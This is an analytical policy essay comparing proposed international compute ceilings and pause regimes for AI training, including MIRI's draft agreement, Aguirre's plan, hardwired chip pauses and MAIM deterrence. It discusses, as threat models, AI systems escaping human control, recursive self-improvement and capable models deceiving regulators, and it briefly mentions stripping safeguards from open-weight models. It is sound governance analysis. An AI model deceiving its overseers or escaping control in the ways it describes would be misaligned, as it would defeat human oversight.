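MIRI also estimates that the agreement would take one to two years to come into effect. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model trained at the ceiling after two years would match one trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the time of drafting, which is more than DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b used. If it falls tenfold a year, the model would match one trained with 10^26 FLOP. So although the ceiling is below the compute used for many 2025 models, a new model trained at the ceiling may be at least as capable as they are by the time the agreement applies.

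The last reason is that governments could not verify the deletion of a dangerous model, partly because training produces many copies of it. Barnett, who helped to draft the agreement, notes that someone might also recover a model's parameters through a side-channel attack, which infers secret information from a chip's physical behaviour, such as its power use. This would be easier for the developer than for an outsider, so even tamper-proof records of a training run might not satisfy a rival state.

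If such a model existed, inspectors would have to monitor how its developer used its chips, and they might arrive after a copy had already left the developer's computers. Barnett lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI and rates five as almost impossible to reverse. Three of those five are creating a catastrophically dangerous model, releasing one, and releasing models that can operate without people. The other two are continued efficiency gains and new approaches to AI.

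### Why 10^24 rather than another low number

These reasons support a low ceiling, but uncertainty alone can't select 10^24 FLOP. If nobody knows how much compute is dangerous, nobody knows that 10^24 FLOP is safe, or even 10^23. Taken literally, the argument from uncertainty would mean banning training altogether, so the specific number has to come from other considerations.

Experience with existing models provides some evidence about where to set the ceiling. Scher and colleagues say that 10^24 FLOP is below the level at which they expect danger with current algorithms, and that it leaves a buffer for algorithmic progress. About 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, and none was a superintelligence.

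The formula for comparing ceilings, introduced earlier, gives a rough idea of how much buffer this experience might justify. Suppose that 10^26 FLOP was not enough to train a superintelligence with the methods of late 2025, and that the agreement takes effect two years later. Suppose also that its research ban then stops further efficiency gains. The safe ceiling depends on how quickly training became more efficient during the delay:

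| Yearly efficiency gain | Ceiling equivalent to 10^26 FLOP in late 2025 | Safety margin left by a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | about 10^25 FLOP | about 11-fold |
| 10× | 10^24 FLOP | none |
| 60× | about 3 × 10^22 FLOP | none, and the ceiling is about 36 times too high |

MIRI offers no such calculation. The assumption about 10^26 could also be too pessimistic, in which case all three ceilings could be higher. But given this range, a person could accept all of MIRI's reasons and still choose a ceiling ten times higher or lower.

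The other consideration is enforcement, which would be harder with a much lower ceiling. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the agreement leaves unmonitored, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, ten weeks to reach 10^23 and two years to reach 10^24, which is unusually long for a training run. To enforce a ban at 10^22, governments would therefore need to find much smaller clusters.

MIRI calls its thresholds a best guess and says it isn't tied to them, which seems the right attitude. Other people with the same fear have proposed higher ceilings, and *How to Catch a GPU* lists MIRI's as the lowest of the four proposals that give a figure. MIRI's argument justifies caution about exceeding what people have already tried, but it doesn't show that 10^24 FLOP is the right ceiling.

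The uncertainty might also shrink if the agreement worked. MIRI thinks reliable predictions may become possible once algorithms and data stop improving, because the assumptions behind scaling laws would then be more secure. Researchers could compare permitted models of different sizes and estimate what a larger one would do. This would give the coalition a reason to reconsider its compute ceiling.

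The ceiling would probably be easier to lower than to raise. The technical body would test new models in the monitored range, and finding a dangerous one would be evidence for a lower limit, while finding a harmless one would reveal little about models a hundred times larger. Either the United States or China could also veto a change. Scher and colleagues regard the veto as protection against short-term pressure to relax the rules, but it would also make a needlessly low ceiling harder to raise.

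### Stopping superintelligence without meaning to freeze AI

MIRI wants the world to have the most advanced AI it can without a substantial increase in catastrophic risk. The agreement's low ceiling makes it look like an attempt to freeze AI at its current level, but MIRI says that is a different aim. Someone worried about job losses, for example, might want to prevent even small improvements, since a slightly better model could replace many more workers.

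MIRI hopes that the unacceptable level of capability is well above that of the best existing models. Because it does not know how far above, it recommends staying below today's frontier to leave a large margin for error. The low ceiling is not based on a belief that a model like DeepSeek-R1 could escape human control.

The agreement allows exceptions above the ceiling and post-training of existing models with up to 10^23 FLOP. A strict freeze would allow neither, since both could produce more capable systems. Under a strict freeze, there would also be no reason to let new models benefit from efficiency gains made before the agreement begins. If researchers found a convincing way to control more capable systems, supporters of MIRI's aim would want to relax the ceiling, while someone worried about jobs might still oppose relaxing it.

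The two aims would have much the same effect, though, on a company that wants to train a better chatbot. The effects would differ only if the evidence improved, and the agreement sets a demanding standard for that. Scher and colleagues suggest that the conditions for lifting the restrictions might include years of success in solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods would work for superintelligence.

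### What people who fear misuse would get

Scher and colleagues expect some people who are not worried about misalignment to support a halt to the development of more capable systems, because it could also reduce the danger of war, mass unemployment, extreme concentrations of power and misuse. Even if researchers solved alignment quickly, governments would probably want years to deal with these other problems. Scher and colleagues suggest strong controls against misuse as one of the conditions for lifting the restrictions.

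Part of their case does not depend on misalignment. They respond to the suggestion that society should build defences and adapt by arguing that some weapons, possibly including biological ones, may remain much easier to use than to defend against. Software may eventually become secure, but attackers could have access to powerful AI before defenders have repaired all the critical systems. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to delay more capable models, even if those models are obedient.

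The agreement would prevent misuse of future models above the ceiling by preventing their training. It would do much less about existing models. People could continue to run all of them, including the 50 to 100 above the ceiling. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could not feasibly prevent the use of models whose parameters are already public.

The limit on post-training would stop large modifications to those models, but a malicious user may need only a small one. If 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP allows roughly $100,000 of compute, far more than the few hundred dollars that Scharre thought might be enough to remove a model's safeguards.

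Inspectors would check that monitored chips were running existing models and not training new ones, but the agreement does not require them to check whether a user was asking one of those models for help with a pathogen. Someone with only a few chips could avoid inspection.

The agreement permits and encourages research on specific applications, including drug discovery, which can produce tools that people also use to search for toxins. Training a new protein model as large as xTrimoPGLM-100B would take about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the ceiling but inside the monitored range. Inspectors could refuse permission or pause the run, so they might catch a dangerous biological model, provided they knew what to look for.

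Scher and colleagues recommend steps that governments could take immediately to address these gaps, including working with China on standards for open-weight models and biological weapons, and protecting AI projects against theft by terrorists. But their illustrative timetable lists preventing the misuse of advanced AI among the problems for the fifth of six stages, after the training ban has come into force.

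### Barnett's definition covers both fears

In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Barnett uses a broader idea of danger than the draft agreement does. The agreement defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Barnett calls a system "catastrophically dangerous" if it meets any one of four conditions:

- It can directly cause catastrophic harm.
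- It can substantially help to develop a system that could.
- Someone could modify it so that it causes such harm.
- Someone could modify it so that it helps to develop such a system.

Each of these conditions applies whether a person or the model itself intends the harm. A model that could guide a terrorist through making a pandemic virus would qualify, and so would one that could pursue a destructive plan of its own. Barnett says that if such models existed, inspectors might have to look for prohibited uses, such as biological weapons development and AI research. The conditions about modification matter most for open-weight models, because outsiders can remove their safeguards or train them further.

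The wider definition strengthens the case for controlling training. It would be as hard to verify that a virus-design assistant had been deleted as to verify the deletion of a system that resisted its developers, and either could run on a small cluster once its parameters had spread. Someone who fears only misuse therefore has the same practical reason to stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it.

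It also makes the treatment of existing models harder to defend. Barnett would let people keep running them because, he says, they are not catastrophically dangerous. That is easy to accept if the danger is a superintelligence taking power, since none exists. It is less certain for misuse, because the companies themselves cannot rule out that their models would seriously help with biological weapons. Being unable to rule this out does not show that it happens, so Barnett may be right. But his position depends on a judgement about misuse that MIRI does not really defend when it explains its thresholds.

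If a widely available model did meet the definition, governments could no longer rely on the easier approach of controlling large training runs and leaving inference alone. By Barnett's reasoning, they would also have to find and monitor even small clusters that could run the model, which he thinks may be prohibitively difficult. The ceiling would still prevent more dangerous successors.

Barnett also doubts that governments will recognise when restraint stops being possible. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to tell whether a system could drive AI research by itself, so he recommends acting early. For now he proposes fairly modest measures: tracking chips, keeping the chip supply chain concentrated, improving ways to monitor data centres, and requiring companies to report what their models can do. These would allow a government to impose a ceiling later without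 committing it to one today.

That conclusion is more cautious, though it rests on much the same uncertainty. It will not satisfy someone who thinks companies are about to train a dangerous model, because tracking chips would not stop the training. A government that is less sure could use it to act on MIRI's argument without accepting MIRI's compute ceiling.

### Whether the ceiling is worth its cost

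Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their plan, the world would lose some useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, and investors and companies would suffer. They also note that inspections might expose secrets and that governments could abuse their new powers over chips and researchers.

Countries without large AI companies would have their own objection. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) examines Brazil and Mexico and takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the ceiling, as the minimum for a model to meet a country's strategic needs. Either country could run and adapt an existing open-weight model, but it could not train an equivalent of its own, even though American and Chinese companies had already done so.

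The main reply is that the alternative is worse. According to Scher and colleagues, many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. They reject waiting for clearer signs of danger because nobody can reliably predict when those signs will appear. They say a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but concede that it might not be long enough.

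MIRI also argues that its proposed halt is relatively permissive. Destroying the world's AI chips would make it much harder for a country to break the agreement quickly, but it would also end the benefits of existing AI. The draft agreement instead lets owners keep their chips, factories make new ones and people use existing models. MIRI says that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but defends it here by arguing that a limit on compute would fail if algorithms continued to improve.

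A 10% chance of extinction would justify very large sacrifices if the plan removed much of the risk, but it doesn't show that this plan is better than a less burdensome one. To defend a ceiling of 10^24 over one of 10^25, MIRI would have to show that the lower ceiling reduces the risk enough to justify the extra restriction. That is very hard because MIRI doesn't know how much compute is dangerous.

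The reply is also unlikely to persuade the allies Scher and colleagues hope to attract. Someone who doubts that AI will escape human control has no reason to accept that doing nothing carries a 10% chance of extinction from misalignment. That person would weigh decades of restrictions against harms that Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive. The restrictions would also offer little protection against models already in circulation.

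## Treaty proposals with ceilings from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP two years before MIRI did. Andrea Miotti, who was then at the AI company Conjecture, has since moved to a ceiling a thousand times higher, and other people who fear losing control of AI have proposed 10^25 or 10^27. They broadly share MIRI's fear, so something else must explain why their numbers differ so much.

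### Miotti's two ceilings

Miotti's 2023 draft would have banned AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and required states to regulate those above 10^21, which 16 H100s could reach in less than a day. States would have had to stop anyone, including their own armed forces, from training, deploying, transferring, possessing or using a banned system. OpenAI would have had to withdraw GPT-4, which MIRI's later agreement would leave in use.

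The preamble recognises that the danger can come from uncontrolled AI systems or from human misuse. The introduction quotes predictions that AI would soon help people make biological weapons and that rogue systems could escape control within a few years. The proposed remedy addresses loss of control more than misuse. A new international agency would study how to control very powerful systems, and it could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could safely build human-level AI and superintelligence.

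Miotti uses compute as a proxy for capability but doesn't explain why he set the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP. He expects dangerous systems to need less compute over time, so his draft would have governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ceiling and, he assumes, lower it. The draft defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers do most of their training with lower-precision numbers, so a literal reading would leave much of that computation uncounted.

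*A Narrow Path*, which Miotti and colleagues wrote for the campaign group ControlAI, proposes much higher limits. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the April 2025 version would ban training above 10^27 FLOP and require a licence from 10^25. A developer would also need a licence to modify a model in a way that made it more capable, however little compute it took. The proposal would also limit computing speed, with a ban above 10^19 FLOP/s and licences required from 10^17.

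In less than two years Miotti's ceiling rose a thousandfold, although he had predicted in his treaty that it would need to come down. If training runs grew fivefold a year, their growth accounts for a factor of 25 at most. The threshold for oversight rose even more, from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, which exempted most ordinary developers from the compute rules. *How to Catch a GPU* gives the new numbers without the reasons for them. But a government would find the 2025 ceiling far easier to accept, because it was above the compute used to train the best existing model, while the 2023 ceiling was below it.

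### A ceiling for superintelligence only

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, also proposes a ban above 10^27 FLOP, which governments could later adjust. He makes the proposal in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). His concern is loss of control, because he thinks nobody could control a superintelligence. He explains the number only briefly, noting that 10^27 FLOP was more compute than anyone had used to train a model at the time, and that a better understanding of how capability grows with compute might justify a higher or lower figure.

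Aguirre doesn't expect this ceiling to make AI safe. He wants to prohibit superintelligence, which he distinguishes from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly capable AI that works on its own and can do many kinds of tasks. He concedes that a compute limit, unless it is quite low, probably won't prevent AGI powerful enough to disrupt society or cause acute harm. He relies on licensing and liability law to address those risks.

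Companies would face strict liability for a system that combined all three properties, so they would have to pay for the harm it caused even if they had taken reasonable care. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A company could avoid the stricter rules by showing that its system lacked one of the properties, or that its training compute was no more than a tenth of the ceiling. Aguirre hopes that most companies would then decide not to build AGI until they could make it trustworthy.

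*How to Catch a GPU* classes Aguirre's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP as a licensing requirement, but his original proposal, in *Keep the Future Human*'s *Appendixes*, would only require developers to register such training runs in a government database. Approval depends on what the system can do. A system that is strong in two of the three properties needs registration before training and a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptably low, before release. A system that is strong in all three needs approval before training starts. The compute ceiling applies in addition to these rules, as a backstop.

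Keep the Future Human addresses misuse in these lower tiers. Before releasing an AGI, a developer would have to show that it was robust to malicious use. The proposal also suggests extra scrutiny for an expert virology system, even if it is narrow and can't act on its own. It doesn't exempt open-weight models, and it says regulators should assume that somebody will remove any safeguard that can be removed. Because these rules cover misuse, Aguirre doesn't need a ceiling low enough to prevent it.

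His counting method makes the ceiling stricter than it looks, because it traces the computation behind a model's output back through everything that contributed to it, including data preparation. If a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, the large model's training counts too. The tracing stops where a human has significantly changed the input. Experiments that people looked at and discarded don't count. Two companies could report the same compute for their final training runs but have very different totals, so a published estimate of one run's compute may not show whether the model was legal.

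### What the speed limits are for

A training ceiling doesn't stop a developer from running thousands of copies of the finished model or connecting it to other models and software. Aguirre also wants to ban systems that run faster than 10^20 FLOP/s, because he thinks runaway superintelligence could come from a system of connected networks, not just from one enormous one.

By his rough conversion, about 1,000 H100s running a model perform 10^18 FLOP/s, so the ban would start at around 100,000 H100s. A terrorist running one stolen model on a few chips would be far below that limit. The speed limit is a precaution against a system that could outthink or outpace the people supervising it, and it would do almost nothing to prevent misuse by small groups.

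It isn't entirely clear what would count towards the limit. The definition divides the compute used for each successive output by the time between outputs, which suggests that a company could serve millions of unrelated users without adding their compute together. But the appendixes also approximate this figure by the total speed of the cluster that runs the model, and by that measure a popular chatbot might exceed the limit. Regulators would have to settle this before they could enforce the limit.

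Speed limits would also slow training, if they applied to it. A cluster at Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s would take just under four months to perform 10^27 operations. At the limit of 10^19 FLOP/s in *A Narrow Path*, it would take more than three years. Under the lower limit, developers would find it hard to reach the training ceiling, let alone exceed it, without first breaking the speed limit. Inspectors could notice that breach well before a prohibited run was complete.

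### Whether 10^27 is still above the frontier

When Aguirre published his chapter in February 2025, a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would not have stopped any existing model. The largest published estimate of training compute later that year was Epoch AI's, of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, which xAI released in July. That is half the 10^27 ceiling and 500 times MIRI's ceiling.

There appears to be no comparable public estimate for the leading models of 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Extrapolation doesn't help much, because the result can fall well below or well above the ceiling depending on the starting point. Fivefold yearly growth from the leading models of mid-2024 gives roughly 4 × 10^26 FLOP by October 2026, while the same growth rate from Grok 4 gives nearly 4 × 10^27.

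A ceiling above every existing model would require companies to forgo only models they might have built later. If one company has already passed 10^27 FLOP, a ceiling there would stop it from training larger models while its rivals caught up, which would give its government a new reason to refuse. Aguirre could reply that the number was only a starting point, but if it were raised to stay above the largest models, companies would in effect have set their own limit by training larger ones.

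### The Pause Button

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips that would make training above some threshold practically impossible. *How to Catch a GPU* lists their proposal as a ban above 10^25 FLOP, and since Raymond Koopmanschap co-wrote both, this is presumably what they intended. But the 2025 paper itself only mentions 10^25 as an example of an initial ceiling in other people's proposals, and says that crossing it would trigger greater scrutiny, which is what a reporting threshold does.

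The paper lists misuse and loss of control together, citing disinformation, cyber attacks, faster development of biological and chemical weapons, economic upheaval, a gradual loss of human agency and, at the extreme, permanent loss of control. Al Ramiah and colleagues don't say which of these dangers begins at 10^25 FLOP. They describe the purpose of the pause more narrowly, as preventing AI too powerful to control.

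Their argument for using compute also fits loss of control best. Tests for dangerous abilities can only find dangers that testers think to look for, and an advanced system might fail in ways nobody has foreseen. A compute limit applies whether or not anyone has foreseen the danger. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, because testers know roughly what to look for.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a useful way to keep a ceiling up to date. An expert panel would track how models perform on a broad set of tests. When a new model matched an older one's results with less compute, the panel would lower the ceiling accordingly. The tests would only measure how much more developers can do with the same compute, so they wouldn't have to identify the exact point at which a model becomes dangerous. A panel could use this method with a ceiling at any level, but it would need some other reason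 for choosing the initial ceiling.

### A pause built into the chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from universities including Berkeley, Stanford and Oxford published a working paper on a "hardwired pause" of perhaps ten years. William Fithian, a statistician, and Wesley Holliday, a philosopher, explained the idea in the Nautilus interview *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Factories would stop making chips that can train leading models and instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but restrict the operations that training requires.

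Fithian and Holliday also summarised the case with the economist Barry Eichengreen, another of the paper's authors, in the commentary *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* (2026), which Mint carried in English. They say that older chips would gradually go out of service, so that nobody could use them to restart the race. Some of the new chips could have one approved model's parameters built permanently into their circuits. Such chips already exist, but few companies want them because a better model soon comes along, a problem that a pause would remove.

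Eichengreen and colleagues state a broad rationale for a pause. They begin with warnings that AI threatens human existence, then describe the aim as avoiding overwhelming disruption to society and national security. They leave it to policymakers to decide whether a pause is desirable, and argue only that it is feasible and could last. Their summary contains no FLOP figure. Training would stop near the frontier at the time the pause took effect, whether or not that level was safe.

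The argument that such a treaty is feasible depends on how few companies can make advanced chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines that print the finest circuits, and it relies on a single German firm, Zeiss, for their mirrors. Shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Eichengreen and colleagues accept that someone could secretly train a small model on a single computer. But they say a violator would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to go well beyond GPT-6 Astra, and would have to convince the world that the chips were being used for something else.

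They also list what could go wrong. Governments might lack the patience to cooperate for so long, and a pause might fail if nobody counted existing chips thoroughly enough. Companies that own approved models could become protected monopolies. Scientists who need to train models might have to work in internationally supervised facilities. Eichengreen and colleagues argue that the United States and China would have a reason not to cheat because they would be in a repeated game, in which each could expect to lose more when cooperation collapsed than it had gained in the short term by cheating.

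The least secure assumption is about how quickly training becomes more efficient, which Eichengreen and colleagues say would partly determine the length of the pause. If efficiency tripled each year, which is the lowest of the common estimates, a training run that needs 300,000 chips today would need about five after ten years. The pause could last a decade only if these gains slowed sharply. They might, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but MIRI thought it necessary to restrict the research as well, which the commentary does not propose.

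### Misusing an approved model

A hardwired pause would do little to stop people from misusing approved models. Factories would be making chips designed to run those models quickly, so access would probably get cheaper. A model that can help someone find flaws in a hospital's software before the pause could still do so after the pause begins, and on better hardware.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) distinguishes government restrictions on training, such as compute thresholds, from restrictions on inference. Restrictions on inference are meant to prevent misuse or to stop AI systems from automating AI research without control. A government might need one or both kinds, depending on the dangers it faces.

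Barnett suggests that inspectors could check that chips run only approved, non-dangerous models, rather than look for prohibited uses. Inference-only chips could enforce this automatically. Holliday says that manufacturers could set these chips to run only approved models, which would block stolen models and models with their safeguards removed. Older chips would remain unrestricted until they went out of service.

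But checking which model a chip runs is enough only if the model is harmless in anyone's hands, because the check doesn't distinguish a vaccine researcher from a terrorist who asks the same question. A panel would have to approve only models that are safe even when misused, and one worried mainly about loss of control might approve an obedient model that isn't. Chips with built-in parameters could make misuse harder to stop, because if users found a way around an approved model's safeguards, its developer couldn't retrain the copies already built into circuits and would have to add filters around them.

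The high ceilings have the same gap, since any model below them remains legal to train, subject to the other rules. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* deal with it better because both include licences, and *Keep the Future Human* also includes tests of robustness to malicious use.

### Where the factor of a thousand comes from

The proposals compare as follows. "Oversight" covers anything from registration to continuous monitoring.

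| Proposal | Training banned above | Oversight of training from | Speed banned above | Oversight of speed from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | No figure | No figure |
| MIRI draft agreement, 2025 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | No figure | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10^25 FLOP, as an example | No figure | No figure | 10^20 FLOP/s, as an example |
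| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| *Keep the Future Human*, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |
| Hardwired pause, 2026 | Near the frontier, no figure | No figure | No figure | No figure |

None of these proposals gives a measured point at which training becomes dangerous, and neither Aguirre nor MIRI claims to know it. Aguirre's ceiling is a thousand times higher than MIRI's, although he invokes the same precautionary principle and warns that it is dangerous to develop systems first and decide afterwards whether they are deeply unsafe.

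The two proposals differ partly in their safety margins. If training a superintelligence with current methods took 10^27 FLOP, MIRI's ceiling would leave a thousandfold margin and Aguirre's would leave none. Efficiency gains make both ceilings less safe. At a tenfold gain each year, three years of unrestricted progress in algorithms would close the gap between the two proposals, because a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would then match one trained with 10^27 today. MIRI therefore wants to stop that progress, while Aguirre would rely on lowering the ceiling. He cites a much slower rate, 2.5-fold a year for image recognition, and says that if it also held for the most capable AI systems, a fixed limit wouldn't be useful for very long.

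The ceiling also serves a different purpose in each proposal. Aguirre relies on licences, liability and safety cases to deal with dangerous models below the ceiling, so the ceiling has to stop only the worst outcome. MIRI has far less trust in anyone's ability to judge a powerful model by testing it. Even if two people put the danger point in the same place, one who thinks regulators can recognise a dangerous system in time will accept a high ceiling with licensing below it, while one who expects a capable system to deceive regulators will not. This seems to be the deepest disagreement between the two proposals, and more data on training compute wouldn't resolve it.

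Political feasibility favours a higher ceiling. Aguirre presents his plan as minimally invasive, with duties for only a few large companies, and imagines it starting with a request from the American president to stop runs above 10^27. The request could lapse if other countries refused to follow. He says he would also endorse *A Narrow Path*, which would channel all frontier development through one international institution, but that it would take even more political will. A ceiling of 10^24 would be harder still to adopt because so many existing models exceed it. A high ceiling may therefore prevent more harm if governments would reject a lower one. However, a ceiling chosen on this political judgement could still be too high to work.

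### The breakout objection

One objection to the higher ceilings comes from nuclear arms control. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to notice a violation and respond. This interval is called breakout time. If a compute ceiling were just below the danger point, a violator could reach a dangerous model with very little further work. On this view, a ceiling should be low enough that getting from the best legal model to a dangerous one would take years, even if the best legal model is harmless.

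How much a violator gains by continuing to train a legal model depends on how much compute a dangerous model takes. Suppose the legal model took 10^27 FLOP and the violator's cluster performs 10^20 FLOP/s. If a dangerous model takes 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the violator needs just under four months, half the time it would take from scratch. If a dangerous model takes 10^28 FLOP, starting from the legal model saves the same four months out of more than three years. In terms of compute alone, the legal model is therefore a large advantage only if the ceiling is very close to the amount of compute at which models become dangerous, and no one can rule that out.

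However, compute isn't the only advantage of a developer that has legally trained a model at 10^27 FLOP. It also has the data centre, the engineers and the experience, and the model may help to improve its successor. If AI systems speed up AI research, and better ones speed it up more, progress just before the danger point could be faster than at any earlier stage. This is the strongest part of the objection, and it applies especially to loss of control, because the feared system is more advanced than anything yet built. For misuse, a model that is already legal may be dangerous, in which case the ceiling leaves no gap between permitted and dangerous models.

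A supporter of the higher ceilings can answer that breakout time depends on how fast a violator can compute, as well as on how much more computation it needs. *A Narrow Path* would limit clusters to 10^19 FLOP/s. A cluster at that limit would need more than three years to perform 10^27 operations, so a violator who wanted to finish sooner would first have to assemble a much bigger one. Aguirre would have chips stop working unless a remote authority kept renewing its permission in small amounts. Governments could lengthen the breakout time by tightening these controls, without changing the ceiling. This answer depends on the controls working, and a state with thousands of chips on its own territory would have ample opportunity to tamper with them.

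The objection also applies to MIRI's agreement. A government that expelled the inspectors could take the larger models still in use and continue training them on the chips in its data centres. To set such a government further back, the other parties would have to insist that governments destroy existing models, which couldn't be verified, or give up much of their hardware. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP stops the starting point from moving any closer to the danger, whereas under a ceiling of 10^27 it could keep moving closer until legal models reached the limit.

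## The Superintelligence Strategy and its split between terrorists and rival states

A treaty that caps training compute requires rival states to accept the same limit and keep to it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubt that rival states would, and their plan for the United States has no cap on training compute. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies.

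*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists through nonproliferation, which means controlling chips, guarding model parameters and building safeguards into models. It predicts that the threat of sabotage will deter states from racing to superintelligence. It otherwise recommends that the United States keep developing AI for its economy and armed forces.

The Superintelligence Strategy uses nonproliferation against terrorists and deterrence against rival states, and each is meant to address both misuse and loss of control. Nonproliferation is also meant to stop a terrorist from deliberately releasing an AI system that nobody can control. Deterrence is also meant to stop a government from misusing a perfectly obedient superintelligence to conquer its rivals.

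### Keeping AI from terrorists

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Both are physical goods that are hard to do without and that only a few suppliers can make. Sellers would need a licence and would have to declare the recipients. Officials would check that the chips stayed where their owners said they were and that discarded chips did not end up on the black market. Software built into the chips could confirm their location and shut them down if someone moved them to an unauthorised country.

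The next step is to stop thieves and disloyal employees from copying a model's parameters. Finally, developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter their inputs and outputs, and check the identity of customers who need sensitive abilities such as expert help with virology.

The comparison with uranium no longer holds once a model exists. Every bomb needs its own uranium, but anyone with a model's file can copy it and, by Barnett's account, run it on a few chips. If officials could account for 99.9% of a million chips, the missing thousand would be too few to train a leading model in a reasonable time but enough to run more than a hundred copies of one.

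Chip controls would still limit misuse that needs a lot of hardware, such as a criminal gang using thousands of AI agents to attack computer networks at once. The controls are weakest against biological attacks, which are among the main reasons for having them, because someone who wanted step-by-step help with a pathogen would need only one copy of a model.

An open-weight model also bypasses the other two measures, since nobody has to steal its weights and users can remove its safeguards. *Superintelligence Strategy* acknowledges that releasing weights cannot be undone. Its nonproliferation plan can work well only for models whose weights developers keep private.

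### Threatening the data centre

For rival states, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A government that sees a rival approaching superintelligence has reason to disable the rival's project before it succeeds. If every government expects such sabotage, none should think it can reach superintelligence alone.

The main trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research completely and design their own successors. Governments would watch for it by spying on one another. An alarmed government could begin with covert sabotage, then move to open cyber attacks, physical attacks on data centres and, at the extreme, wider hostilities. The early steps are meant to give the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also propose that companies build data centres in remote places, so that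 an attack would kill fewer people.

"Superintelligence Strategy" denies that it is calling for attacks, and compares its argument to the work of Cold War analysts who described mutual assured destruction without wanting a nuclear war. But it also recommends ways to make the arrangement it describes more stable, so it is defending that arrangement as well as predicting it.

This approach needs no common ceiling because each government decides for itself when a foreign project has become intolerable. A government can threaten sabotage without relying on its rival to keep a promise. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider a voluntary moratorium unenforceable. Armed forces want some of the same abilities that would trigger a pause, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

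### When states disagree about loss of control

The Superintelligence Strategy addresses loss of control in several places. Nonproliferation deals with people who would release a rogue system on purpose, and deterrence deals with the risk that a government or company loses control of AI that is recursively improving itself. People could also lose control gradually by handing more decisions to machines, and tracking chips or threatening data centres would do little to prevent that.

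In the case of a recursion, deterrence has an advantage over a treaty based only on loss of control, because a government has reason to stop a rival's project whether or not it thinks the rival will keep control of its superintelligence. It should fear domination if it thinks the rival will keep control, and destruction if it thinks the rival will lose it. Oscar Delaney makes the same point from China's side in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, arguing that an American system that escaped control would be no better for China than one that obeyed Washington.

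But the two fears lead to the same policy only towards a rival's project. A government that fears domination will threaten its rival's project and hurry its own, while one that fears loss of control has to restrain both. If both governments dismiss the danger of losing control and advance at the same pace, neither is about to be dominated, so neither has much reason to sabotage the other. Both could then start a recursion, and deterrence would have failed without anyone carrying out a threat or backing down from one.

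If only one government is worried, it may attack over what the other sees as ordinary product development. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. He also suggests that the US government might mistake a Chinese threat for a bluff, because China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them.

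*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to calculate the costs at which a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. Its model includes a "safe loss", in which a rival wins but the state remains safe. Two governments that accept the model could still choose differently if they disagree about how likely or how bad the outcomes are.

### A line that nobody can see

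Much of the published criticism concerns the trigger. In MIRI's essay *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, who also helped draft MIRI's agreement, argues that a recursion could be over before a rival noticed it. AI systems also take over research gradually, so a state could advance in small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied to several critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They say that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. They also argue that a vague line can deter. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyber attack with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem reluctant to test where that threshold lies.

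That example shows that deterrence can survive some ambiguity about the response. But a government that would know at once if its power grid had gone down might not know that AI systems in a foreign company had started doing nearly all the research. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, describes how spies might mistake a stockpile of chips for a superintelligence project when China was only expanding its cloud computing, or miss a new model design that needed little hardware. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because its developers had needed far less computing infrastructure than their American competitors.

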